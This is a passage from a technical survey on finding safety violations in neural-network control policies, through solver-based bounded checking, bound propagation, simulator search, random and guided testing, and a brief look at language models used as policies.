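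Each query had a ten-minute limit, after which the result was "unknown". Shrinking Pensieve's layers from 128 neurons to 64 cut the network from about 103,000 parameters to 27,000. The smaller network produced about 45% fewer unknown results and earned almost the same reward. In CMARS, adding a third layer made the checks harder and did not reliably improve behaviour. With 15 levels, the three-layer network had substantially more violations than the two-layer one.

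No solver was best in every case. The study used Marabou, which works through the cases of each ReLU; Gurobi, a general optimiser that represents those cases with on/off variables; and α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on the outputs and splits the input region when they are too loose. Gurobi settled every query for the two-layer CMARS networks but timed out on some queries for the three-layer ones. On the three-layer network with 15 levels, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. Marabou could not read Pensieve's architecture. For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the queries settled by Gurobi or α,β-CROWN were settled by only one of them.

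The results also depended on the size of the region X. When each of Aurora's nine inputs was limited to the middle 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Over the full ranges, only Gurobi finished, and it found violations of all three properties. The smaller region is only about 4% of the full region by volume (0.7⁹), and it leaves out the extreme conditions in which a controller is most likely to receive unfamiliar inputs.

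Every check in the study concerns a single decision. The input may include a window of past measurements, but there is no transition relation, so the solver never computes the consequences of an action. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a proof over the whole of X covers the policy's decision at any state in X, whatever run led there. But like other step-wise checks, such a proof can miss failures that only a search over a sequence of steps can find. The small controller passes both kinds of check: its action never changes by more than x does, and it never rises when x rises. Yet x can still reach 1.5, past the limit of 1.4.

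Without a transition relation, some violations may also involve inputs that no real run produces. In Pensieve, for example, limits set separately on each input don't enforce the link between a chunk's throughput and its download time. The researchers handle this by examining the violation and tightening the limits if the situation is unrealistic.

### Failures nobody thought of

An audit finds only the failures that someone thought to write down as formulas. Even a long list of UNSAT verdicts gives no information about any other failure.

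Comparative properties help because one general statement covers many situations that nobody had in mind. The property checked for CMARS was that small changes in the input should not cause large changes in the allocation. The solver found a violation in a nearly idle network, without anyone having to suspect one there.

But people still have to choose the inputs, directions and tolerances, and experts chose all of them in the diffRL study. The rules can also be too strict. For example, it may be sensible to ignore one poor bandwidth reading after a steady rise, and the auditor would then have to exclude such histories from X. A policy that always returns the same action passes every robustness and monotonicity check, even if it is useless. Zangooei and colleagues therefore recommend these checks for policies that already earn a good reward.

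They also suggest two ways to rely less on the auditor's ability to imagine failures. The first is to have f compare two policies, such as a new network and a trusted older controller, and search for inputs on which their actions differ greatly. This requires no list of situations, but someone has to judge each case because a better policy should sometimes act differently from the old one. The second, which they leave to future work, is to derive monotonicity properties from recorded data by looking for inputs that consistently push the action in one direction. If the recorded actions come from the policy under audit, this would detect departures from its usual behaviour, but if the policy consistently moved the wrong way, the derived property would be wrong too.

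## Searching with a solver over copies of the network

A policy network maps one state to one action, but the bounded query covers a sequence of states. To encode the query for a solver, the auditor *unrolls* the network by writing out one copy for each step of the trace and joining the copies with the transition relation.

### From a loop to one formula

For the small controller with k = 3, the unknowns are the states x_0, …, x_3, the disturbances d_0, d_1, d_2, and the outputs of the two neurons in each copy of the network. Call those outputs p_t and q_t. For t = 0, 1 and 2, the formula requires that

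p_t = ReLU(x_t − 1), q_t = ReLU(−x_t − 1),

x_{t+1} = x_t − p_t + q_t + d_t, with −0.5 ≤ d_t ≤ 0.5.

The initial condition adds the constraint x_0 = 0, and the negated property adds the constraint that at least one of x_0, …, x_3 is 1.4 or more. The three copies share the same weights and differ only in the values that pass through them.

Eliyahu and colleagues automated this step in whiRL. The user supplies the network, the range of each input, the conditions I, T and B, and the number of states. whiRL places the copies side by side as one large network and passes it to Marabou. Solvers for neural networks usually check whether some input satisfying P has an output satisfying Q, so whiRL puts I and T into P and the bad states into Q. Because T depends on the actions, P has to constrain the network's outputs as well as its inputs, which Marabou allows. The bad states in their case studies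 also depend on the network's output, so the last state needs its own copy, and k transitions require k + 1 copies. In the small controller, B depends only on x, so three copies are enough.

Most of this formula is linear, and solvers can handle thousands of linear constraints quickly. The ReLUs and the "or" in the property are the hard parts.

### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

One approach is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which looks for values that satisfy a set of linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose y = ReLU(z), and z is known to lie between L and U, with L < 0 < U. Akintunde and colleagues use the standard encoding, which adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

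y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Uδ, y ≤ z − L(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0, so z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ z, so z ≤ 0. The variable δ therefore indicates whether the neuron is on or off, and the encoding is exact.

Any valid bounds L and U give the same solutions, but the choice affects how long the search takes. A MILP solver typically starts by letting each switch δ be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear problem. If that problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the solver can stop. Otherwise it fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, solving the linear problem again each time. With L = −1 and U = 1, the loosened constraints allow y to be as high as 0.5 when z = 0, where the true value is 0. With L = −100 and U = 100, they allow 50.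 Loose bounds therefore produce many false solutions, which the solver has to eliminate by fixing switches one at a time.

MILP solvers also do not accept strict inequalities (< and >), only constraints such as ≤ and ≥. Akintunde and colleagues therefore require the property to use strict inequalities, so that its negation uses ≤ or ≥. The small controller's property, x < 1.4, meets this requirement because its negation is x ≥ 1.4.

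### Splitting into cases

Marabou belongs to another family, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case analysis with a procedure for arithmetic. For each ReLU, the solver can split the problem into two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and y = z and the other with z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Once it has chosen a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain.

Splitting on every ReLU in advance is practical only for tiny networks, so the solver first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints and checks whether they also satisfy the ReLUs. It splits on a ReLU only when it cannot repair a mismatch another way. If a partial set of cases already contradicts the linear constraints, the solver discards every combination that contains it. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Marabou combines this kind of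 complete search with convex optimisation and methods that compute bounds, and can divide a query among several processors.

### Solving the small controller

Solvers can avoid much of the splitting by first working out which values each variable can take. This method, called *bound propagation*, starts from the range of the initial states and pushes that range through the network and the transition relation, one step at a time.

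In the small controller, x_0 = 0, so both neurons receive −1 and output 0. The disturbance then puts x_1 between −0.5 and 0.5. At the next step, neither neuron can receive more than −0.5, so both output 0 again, and x_2 lies between −1 and 1. None of these states can reach 1.4, so the query is UNSAT for k = 1 and k = 2 without any case splitting.

For k = 3, the neurons at the third step receive at most 0, so they output 0 again, and x_3 lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This range includes bad states, but bound propagation may overestimate ranges, so on its own it can only return "unknown".

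The bounds have still done most of the work. Six ReLUs have 2⁶ = 64 on/off patterns, and the bounds show that all six are off. Every p_t and q_t is therefore 0, and a linear program remains:

x_3 = d_0 + d_1 + d_2, with |d_t| ≤ 0.5 and x_3 ≥ 1.4.

The disturbances 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 solve it and give the trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, so the verdict is SAT. A solver may return any solution, so it could also find 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, which ends at exactly 1.4. Feeding 0, 0.5 and 1 to the network confirms the first trace, since the action is 0 each time. The controller fails because it does nothing until x has passed 1, by which time a single disturbance can carry x over the limit.

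### When the bounds are too loose

If the limit were 1.6 instead of 1.4, the controller would be safe, since x never exceeds 1.5, but plain ranges can't show this beyond the third step. With x_3 between −1.5 and 1.5, the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the largest state, the largest action and the largest disturbance gives x_4 ≤ 2.5. But the action is +0.5 only when x_3 is −1.5, so this sum combines values that can't occur together. The error grows with each step, giving upper bounds of 4.5 for x_5 and 8.5 for x_6.

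An exact search avoids this problem. With k = 4 there are eight ReLUs and 256 on/off patterns, but the bounds fix the first six ReLUs, leaving two undecided. These two cannot both be on, because x_3 would have to be above 1 and below −1 at once. In each of the three remaining cases, the state after the policy's action is at most 1, so x_4 ≤ 1.5 and the query is UNSAT.

A more careful form of bound propagation replaces each range with linear functions of the inputs, one below the true value and one above it, which preserves some of the connection between x and π(x). With well-chosen functions, the bound on x_4 falls to about 1.58, which is low enough, but the bound on x_5 is about 1.61, which is slightly too high.

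*Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the problem into pieces and bounding each one separately. If x_4 ≥ 0, the second neuron is off, and the linear bounds give x_5 ≤ 1.5. If x_4 ≤ 0, the first neuron is off, and they give x_5 ≤ 0.5, so one split is enough to prove the property for step 5. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN combines splitting with linear bounds, processing many pieces in parallel on graphics processors and splitting only the inconclusive ones further. Marzari and colleagues note that the number of pieces still grows exponentially in the worst case.

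### Why each extra step costs so much

If a network has n ReLUs, there are 2^n on/off patterns for one decision and 2^(kn) for k decisions. The network in Aurora, the congestion controller, has 48 neurons, which gives about 3 × 10^14 patterns for one copy and about 3 × 10^144 for ten. Solvers rule out nearly all of these without checking each one, so the count is a worst case and a poor guide to how long a given search will take. But no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Deciding whether a single ReLU network can produce a given output is already NP-complete. Akintunde and colleagues proved that checking a bounded safety property is coNP-complete, the corresponding class for proving that something cannot happen. Adding steps therefore makes the problem bigger but does not move it into a harder class.

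Eliyahu and colleagues saw an opportunity in how small the networks were. Of 13 learned computer systems they listed, seven used fewer than 100 neurons. Experts had already chosen informative inputs, such as packet loss over recent intervals, so the inputs needed less processing than raw images would.

How an auditor divides the query also matters. When the environment has several possible responses, the auditor can put all of them into one large formula or write a separate, smaller formula for each sequence of responses. Akintunde and colleagues compared the two approaches on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a three-by-three grid of slippery ice with two holes. Each move takes the agent in its chosen direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, so k steps have 3^k possible sequences of responses. The network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

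Proving that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with one large formula and about 10 seconds with a separate formula for each sequence of slips. For ten steps, the large formula hit the one-hour limit, while the separate formulas took 111 seconds. Each separate formula follows a single sequence from a known starting square, so its bounds are exact. The large formula needs bounds wide enough to cover all three possible next squares, and these widen further as they pass through the network. The bounds alone settled every separate formula, so the solver did not have to search. The total time for the separate formulas still roughly tripled with each added step, as did the number of sequences.

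Separate problems also help when a violation exists, because several processors can work on them in parallel and the search ends as soon as one finds a violating trace.

### Choosing k and raising it

Eliyahu and colleagues advise starting with a small k and increasing it as time and resources permit. Most of the earlier work is reused, because once the query is UNSAT for k − 1, no state before x_k can be bad, and the next query only needs to check x_k.

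A search is often pointless below a certain value of k. In the small controller, each disturbance adds at most 0.5 and the policy never pushes x away from zero, so x needs at least three steps to reach 1.4. A search that stopped at k = 2 would return UNSAT, but this would be little evidence of the policy's quality.

The argument for accepting a small k is that many bugs appear within a few steps, a claim Akintunde and colleagues base on experience with bounded model checking. This is a good reason to start with short traces, but weak support for checking only those. A search limited to ten steps can find only failures that occur within ten steps, so results from such searches are poor evidence of how many failures occur later. Much of the experience also comes from circuits and programs, whereas a physical system may need time to build up speed or drift before it fails.

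It therefore helps to convert k into real time. In Scheibler and colleagues' cart-pole study, ten steps cover a fifth of a second, which is hardly long enough for a pole to fall. In the VerticalCAS encounters, ten steps cover ten seconds, but the aircraft lose horizontal separation only after 25 seconds, so k = 25 would be the natural choice. With three pilot responses per step, that would mean up to 3^25 separate problems, or about 850 billion. An auditor who can't check that many steps could use longer ones, but the model would then miss whatever happens between them.

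### Combining bounds with exact search

Hosseini and colleagues (2025) combine the fast method with the exact one for policies with memory. Their program first propagates bounds through the network, its memory and the environment for the required number of steps. If the final range satisfies the property, the answer is "true". Otherwise it is "unknown", and the program builds a MILP in which each step's constraints refer to the previous step's variables, so the number of variables grows only linearly with the number of steps. The solver then maximises the quantity that the property limits and compares the result with the limit. On the small controller this would return 1.5 for x_3, which also shows the auditor how far past the limit the state can go.

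They illustrate the difference with a small recurrent network that has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between 0 and 1 (here the subscripts number the inputs, not the steps). At each step its output z becomes

ReLU(ReLU(x_2 − x_1) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + the previous z), starting from 0.

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. Bounds that treat these ranges as unrelated allow z to rise by 1 per step, so they prove that z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three. But both terms depend on the same inputs, and the first is never larger than the second, so z stays at 0.

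The bounds also help the exact search. Since x_1 + x_2 is never negative, its ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the program can omit the ReLU and its switch. Hosseini and colleagues apply this simplification, called *adaptive splitting*, wherever the bounds show that a ReLU is always active or always inactive.

They tested the program on a Lunar Lander policy against two older methods. The first is *RNSVerify*, the method from *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) that rewrites the recurrent network as a memoryless one. The second uses the recursive MILP without bound propagation or adaptive splitting. The times below, in seconds, are for checking whether the lander's tilt is under 9 degrees after a given number of steps.

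| Steps | RNSVerify | MILP alone | MILP with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 437 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 2,241 | 553 |

Most of the improvement over RNSVerify comes from the better MILP. Hosseini and colleagues report that bounds and adaptive splitting add a further speedup of around an order of magnitude for the longer runs, but in their timings for the three tilt limits they tested, the speedup is between 1.3 and 4 times from the fourth step on. It is much larger in the first two steps, where the bounds give the answer without a MILP.

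Bounds can't replace the exact encoding in every search. In a loop search, for example, two ranges that are too wide can overlap even if no run ever returns to the same state. The same paper also uses loops and invariants to handle requirements with no time limit.

### What current tools can handle

Exact solvers are still slow on networks of a size common elsewhere in machine learning. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) used Marabou to check whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit could alter a network's classification. Over 100 images, the check took an average of 314 seconds per image. Each check covered a single pass through the network, while a ten-step search would need ten linked copies of it.

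Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that MILP methods are precise but don't scale to large networks, while methods that propagate sets of states scale better but lose too much precision. Their program, CLIPPER, applies branch and bound to the whole unrolled system. It puts upper and lower linear bounds on both the neurons and the equations of motion, and it can split a neuron's input or a state at any step, as in the split of x_4 above. With the same number of pieces, splitting states in the middle of the run gave final ranges 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial states.

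Six tools were tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The table gives a selection of the run times in seconds. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), and CORA propagates sets of states.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13 |
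| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |

Tools can therefore check fifty steps for some systems, compared with ten in the Lunar Lander test. But no tool solved the docking or quadrotor problems, even though docking has only four state variables. So neither the number of variables nor the number of steps reliably predicts difficulty. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

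These results also do not amount to a search for violating traces. Four of the 12 requirements are false, and for those the paper's table gives only the time each tool took to compute the set of reachable states. The researchers found the failures separately, by sampling runs. If a reachable set overlaps the bad states, an auditor who wants a trace still needs to look for one.

Searching from both ends is another way to reach larger bounds. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the forward calculation with a backward one, which starts from the bad states and works out which states could lead to them. In the small controller, x can reach 1.4 in one step only from 0.9 or above. After two steps forward from the start, x lies between −1 and 1. The two sets overlap between 0.9 and 1, so a violation exists at k = 3, and neither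 calculation had to cover all three steps. Working backwards is harder for a large network because very different states can produce the same action, and the method has to account for all of them.

### Checking a simpler policy instead

An auditor can also replace the network with a *decision tree* before unrolling. The tree chooses an action through a series of threshold tests, such as "is x above 0.8?", and each path through it adds only a few simple conditions to the formula. To extract the tree, the auditor runs the network on many states, records its actions and fits the tree to them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used such a tree-based model in their bounded search of the taxi controller.

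An auditor who searches a substitute for the deployed network, such as a tree, can rerun a violating trace on the original, but an UNSAT verdict covers only the substitute. Suppose a tree approximates the small controller by returning −0.5 when x is above 0.8, +0.5 when x is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. The tree matches the network exactly while x stays between −0.8 and 0.8, but differs from it outside that range, where the failure begins. Under the tree, x never exceeds 1.3, so the query is UNSAT for every k, but the network lets x reach 1.5.

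To apply the verdict to the network, the auditor would have to bound the difference between the network and the tree. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, a solver can check, for each leaf of the tree, whether the network ever picks another action in the region that the leaf covers. Each query needs only one copy of the network, however large k is. Some queries will usually find disagreements near the thresholds, and the model then has to allow both actions there. If the actions are numbers, the auditor can add the largest difference to the disturbance, much as with a learned model of the dynamics. For the tree above, that would raise the disturbance from 0.5 to 1, and the safety verdict would no longer hold.

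Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, use a grid instead of a tree. They divide the states into small boxes and run the network on five random states in each. If the network outputs the same action for at least four of them, they assign that action to the whole box. Otherwise they sample again. When the actions are continuous, they use the average of the sampled actions. An ordinary model checker can then search the resulting finite system.

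The time this takes depends on how many boxes the system can reach, and hardly at all on the size of the network. On mountain car, it took 2,567 seconds for a network with two layers of 16 neurons and 2,574 seconds for one with two layers of 200. Mountain car needed 1.2 million boxes, even though the car started within a range of positions only 0.0001 wide. For a cart with a rotating arm, which has four state variables, the researchers stopped at a million boxes, and the result covered only 24 steps.

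The extracted policies earned rewards close to those of the networks over 500 test runs, but the boxes can still hide failures. If the network goes left in 90% of a box and right in the other 10%, the extracted policy will almost certainly go left throughout the box, and the model will omit any failure that depends on going right there. Jin and colleagues' proofs therefore apply to the system driven by the extracted policy.

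## Searching by running the policy in a simulator

An auditor who has a simulator can search for violating traces without writing a formula. The network runs in the simulator as it would in use, and the search tries one variation after another. This is *explicit-state search*, the method used by the first model checkers in the 1980s. It handles states one at a time, whereas a solver handles whole ranges of them at once.

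### Trying every variation

For the small controller, suppose the disturbance can only be −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The search then goes as follows:

1. Put the simulator in an initial state and save a copy.
2. Run the network on the current state, pick a disturbance not yet tried there, and advance the simulator by one step.
3. Label the new state safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, output the steps so far as a violating trace.
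4. If it is safe, save it and continue from step 2. After k steps, restore the latest saved state that still has an untried disturbance.

If the search tries 0.5 first, it immediately finds the trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5. To show that there is no failure, it would have to try every combination. With b variations per step, there are up to b^k traces of k steps. Three disturbances give 27 traces over three steps, 59,049 over ten and about 3.5 billion over 20. At 1,000 simulator steps per second, the 20-step search would take two months. Marzari and colleagues call this growth "state-space explosion".

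Many of those traces pass through the same states, so the search can record visited states and skip repeats. With these three disturbances, x is always a multiple of 0.5 between −1.5 and 1.5, so there are seven states. Trying all three disturbances in each state takes 21 simulator steps. After that there are no new states to visit, so the search has covered runs of every length, whereas an UNSAT verdict with bound k covers only runs of up to k steps.

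Merging states is easy to get wrong. The saved state has to include everything that can affect the future, such as a clock, the random number generator and any memory in the policy. Skipping visited states can also make the search miss traces when the number of steps is limited. Suppose the disturbance can be 0.25 or 0.5, the limit is three steps, and the search tries 0.25 first. It reaches x = 0.5 after two steps, with one step left, and records it as visited. Later it reaches 0.5 after a single step, skips it, and misses the trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5. The search can avoid this by exploring all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on (*breadth-first search*), or by revisiting a state when more steps remain than on the earlier visit. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes a tool that searches in a simulator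 for any sequence of actions that completes a task. It uses a step limit and skips revisited states, but when it finds no solution it runs a breadth-first search to confirm that the task is impossible.

States made of real numbers rarely repeat exactly. An auditor can round them to a grid so that more of them count as the same state, but failures inside a grid cell can then be missed, as they can inside the boxes that Jin and colleagues use.

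### What the method can and can't cover

Explicit-state search needs no equations, and it can handle large networks because it only runs the network and never analyzes its neurons. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied it to a policy that chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The network had four layers of 512 neurons each, while Aurora, the congestion controller, had 48 neurons in total. The environment was a table of transition probabilities for 717 states and 25 possible treatments, estimated from about 17,000 patient records. Since the search followed only the treatment that the policy chose in each state, it built 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821.

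Once the search has built every reachable state and the probabilities of moving between them, a model checker can compute the probability of failure instead of estimating it from sampled runs. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* uses the same construction. For the sepsis policy, the computed probability of survival was 87.5%, the best that any policy can achieve in that model. Gross nevertheless found a weakness by removing the network's inputs one at a time. The policy relied mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, and much less on the patient's condition. That may work in the model but fail on patients the model represents poorly.

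The main limitation is that the search covers only variations that someone can list. A list that omits the largest disturbances hides failures, just as an under-approximate transition relation does. The omission is easier to overlook in a simulator search because nobody writes the transition relation down.

### The Atari analysis

Atari 2600 games suit this method because their rules exist only as machine code inside an emulator. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Wijk (2021) used the emulator to check seven agents trained with five well-known algorithms. They wrote 43 safety properties by hand for 30 or 31 games (the paper gives both numbers). Many properties say only that the player must not lose a life. Others are specific to a game: the player's gun in Assault must not overheat, and the player in Bowling must always score a strike. The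 researchers call their choice of properties "highly subjective", and some of the properties demand nearly perfect play.

To label a state safe or unsafe, they used three kinds of information:

- *lives*: the state is unsafe if the life counter has dropped since the previous state;
- *score*: in Boxing, for example, the agent has been knocked out once it has lost 100 points;
- *pixels*: a program looks for particular colours in particular places, or follows objects across the screen.

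Overheating in Assault needs a pixel label because it carries the same penalty as any other death. Giacobbe and colleagues report that pixel labels took by far the most work and were the most error-prone.

The games are deterministic apart from how they start. To vary the start, the researchers let each game run for one of 30 different delays before the agent took over, then followed the agent from each of the 30 resulting initial states to the end of the game. Exploring "all traces" in the paper therefore means 30 deterministic runs per analysis, however long the runs are.

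Researchers also add randomness to these games during play. One common method holds each action for three, four or five frames, chosen at random. The analysis left out this randomness, which would have required three branches at every decision and so up to 3^k traces.

In 72 of the 301 analyses (43 properties for each of seven agents), about a quarter, all 30 runs satisfied the property. Twenty-four of the properties were violated by every agent, and only four were satisfied by all of them. An agent must satisfy three of those four to earn even 10% of a human's score, so training for reward would tend to produce them anyway. Training was less reliable for some rules that are easy to follow but matter less to the score. For example, every agent let the gun in Assault overheat, although the agent only had to stop firing for a moment to prevent it.

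Agents with higher rewards also tended to have more safe runs, with a correlation of 0.69. Reward therefore accounts for about half of the variation in safety (0.69² ≈ 0.48), which makes it a useful indicator but a poor substitute for checking the properties.

The violations are stronger evidence than the successes. If the label is right, anyone can replay a run to see the violation, whereas "satisfied" means only that 30 runs showed no violation. If a property failed from 5% of possible starting states, 30 random starts would miss the failure about 21% of the time.

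The paper's conclusion states that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, and that violations are relatively rare. That is hard to square with its results. For an agent trained with DQN, the oldest of the five algorithms, 26 of the 43 properties failed in all 30 runs. For IQN, the algorithm with the most safe runs, 21 did. Some of this reflects how strict the properties are, but the failures were not rare. (Giacobbe and colleagues also turned their search into a shield that blocks unsafe moves during play.)

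### Random testing on the small controller

Random testing runs the policy in a simulator too, but draws the variations at random instead of going through a list. Suppose each disturbance to the small controller is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller does nothing during the first three steps of a run that ends at 1.4 or above, so such a run needs

d_0 + d_1 + d_2 ≥ 1.4.

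The largest possible sum is 1.5, so the failure occurs only if the three disturbances fall short of their maximums by at most 0.1 in total. Each shortfall is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability that the three add up to 0.1 or less is the volume of a small pyramid, 0.1³/6, or about 1 in 6,000. A set of 1,000 three-step runs has about an 85% chance of missing the failure, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 18,000 runs.

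An explicit-state search that tries disturbances of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 needs at most 27 traces to find the failure. It needs so few because the values it tries include the extreme one, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. If the three values were equally likely, one run in 27 would fail, which is over 200 times the rate with uniform disturbances.

The comparison also depends on run length. Over a long run, x has time to drift to the edge of the zone where the policy does nothing, and about 1% of all steps then end at 1.4 or above. A single run of 3,000 steps takes as much simulation as 1,000 runs of three steps but would contain about 30 bad states. An auditor testing this controller randomly should make the runs longer before concluding that the failure is rare. Longer runs would not help find failures that can happen only soon after the start.

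### Guided falsification

*Guided falsification* treats the search as an optimisation problem. It scores each run by how close it came to failing, slightly changes the disturbances or the starting state, and keeps the changes that bring the run closer to failure. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool for learned policies, calls such methods "search-based software testing". Many of them use genetic algorithms.

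For the small controller, the score can be the highest value that x reaches. If all disturbances start at zero, 14 increases of 0.1 are enough to bring x to 1.4. Even if half of the attempted changes go in the wrong direction, the search needs only a few dozen runs, while random testing needs thousands.

The advantage is smaller on real policies. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) tested seven policies, including ones for aircraft collision avoidance and driving. Their guided tester picks a starting state from a pool, changes it slightly, runs the policy, and adds the new starting state to the pool if it leads to a lower reward. It picks a starting state more often if small changes to it greatly affect the reward. With 5,000 tests per policy, the guided tester found more failures than random testing for six of the seven policies.

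The exception was Lunar Lander, where about 0.5% of starts led to a failure and the two methods did equally well. To find out why, the researchers ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starts, which was feasible because each start was only two numbers. The failures were clustered, so a guided search should have been able to home in on them. Mazouni and colleagues take the tie as a sign that making small changes to earlier starts is a limited way to explore. A 0.5% failure rate is also high for a safety audit, so the study provides little evidence about which method would find a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs.

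The study also examined MDPFuzz, a more elaborate tester that favours runs unlike earlier ones. Its developers reported in 2022 that favouring such runs uncovered more failures. Mazouni and colleagues found serious bugs in the original code and wrote their own version. In their tests, the simpler tester always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. For most policies, MDPFuzz also spent more time measuring novelty than running tests.

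Guided falsification is usually the better choice when the variations are continuous or too numerous to list, as long as some quantity in the run measures how near the failure is, such as a car's distance to the vehicle ahead. If the failure depends on one exact combination of events, that quantity can't guide the search, which then has no advantage over a random one. Explicit-state search is preferable in that case if someone can list the combinations. It is also preferable when the auditor needs to know that none of the listed variations causes a failure, because a guided search that finds nothing has ruled out failures only in the runs it tried.

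### Persistent failures of high-scoring controllers

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, used guided search to look for runs that stay away from the target for an entire episode. In one of their two tasks, the controller must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. They compared a deep network with a ten-neuron network and short formulas, having fitted the small network and most of the formulas to the deep network's actions and then tuned them for reward. An evolutionary algorithm proposed a batch of starting states, ran the controller from each, and moved the next batch towards the starts with the largest penalties.

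The controllers looked similar on average in the simulator used for training. The deep network's mean return was −149, where 0 is perfect, and the ten-neuron network's was −157. Two formulas fitted to the deep network averaged −165 and −207. The worst runs differed much more, with returns of −426 for the deep network, −927 for the ten-neuron network and −9,870 for a formula. These runs lasted 1,000 steps instead of the usual 200, so their returns are not directly comparable with the means, but a controller that gets the pendulum upright loses almost nothing in the extra steps.

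The worst of these returns comes from a pendulum that starts at rest, hanging straight down. Both formulas output zero force in exactly that position, so the pendulum never moves and incurs a penalty of π², or about 9.87, at every step, which comes to about 9,870 over 1,000 steps. Random tests would almost never start there. On a real machine, though, a slight vibration might be enough to get the pendulum moving, so this run may matter less than you would expect from its score.

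The repeating runs are more worrying. Cyranka and colleagues also tested the controllers in simulators that used a different numerical method or a shorter time step. A formula from earlier research averaged −150 in the original simulator but −703 with the other numerical method, because from many starts the pendulum kept oscillating and never settled upright. The deep network's average hardly changed, at −138. The simulator's numerical method and time step are therefore part of the auditor's environment model, and a search in one simulator may miss failures that are common in another.

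Computers round numbers, so a run that seems to repeat forever in a simulator might not really do so. To rule this out, the researchers used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value. They proved that several of the formulas have runs that repeat forever without reaching the target, in one case in the simulator they had used for training. Such runs are the kind of liveness violation that a loop search looks for.

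On the pendulum, they found no stable repeating run for the deep network, but they did find runs with returns far below the network's average. On their second task, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, they proved that the deep network has repeating runs, though these are small oscillations around the target. When they halved the time step, they also found runs in which the cart kept speeding up. They had switched off the rule that ends an episode when the cart goes too far. They could not prove how large the penalties were in the deep network's worst runs, because the ranges widen at each step, as in bound propagation.

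In these two tasks, the simpler controllers had more persistent failures than the network they imitated, and the failures were worse. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule. Engineers often prefer a formula or a small network because it is easier to inspect, but this study is a reason to audit the replacement as thoroughly as the original.

### Language models as policies

Explicit-state search only has to run the policy, so the policy can be a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state to the model in a prompt, read an action from its reply, and add to the search only the states this action can lead to. They tested five small open models on three tasks, and the searches that finished covered between 4 and 691 states.

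In Frozen Lake, on a four-by-four grid, four of the models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a small network trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but its search contained only four states. Since the goal is six moves from the start, Mistral could never reach it. Checking a safety property alone doesn't distinguish a careful policy from one that never reaches the goal. In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel.

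The search spent most of its time waiting for the models' replies. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours to cover 17 states of Frozen Lake and hit the five-hour limit on a stock-trading task. Current models are far more capable than these, so the failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the method's restrictions still apply. The model receives only the current state, not earlier steps, and a fixed random seed makes it give the same reply to the same prompt. Replies vary in normal use, and the search does not cover those that the fixed seed excludes.

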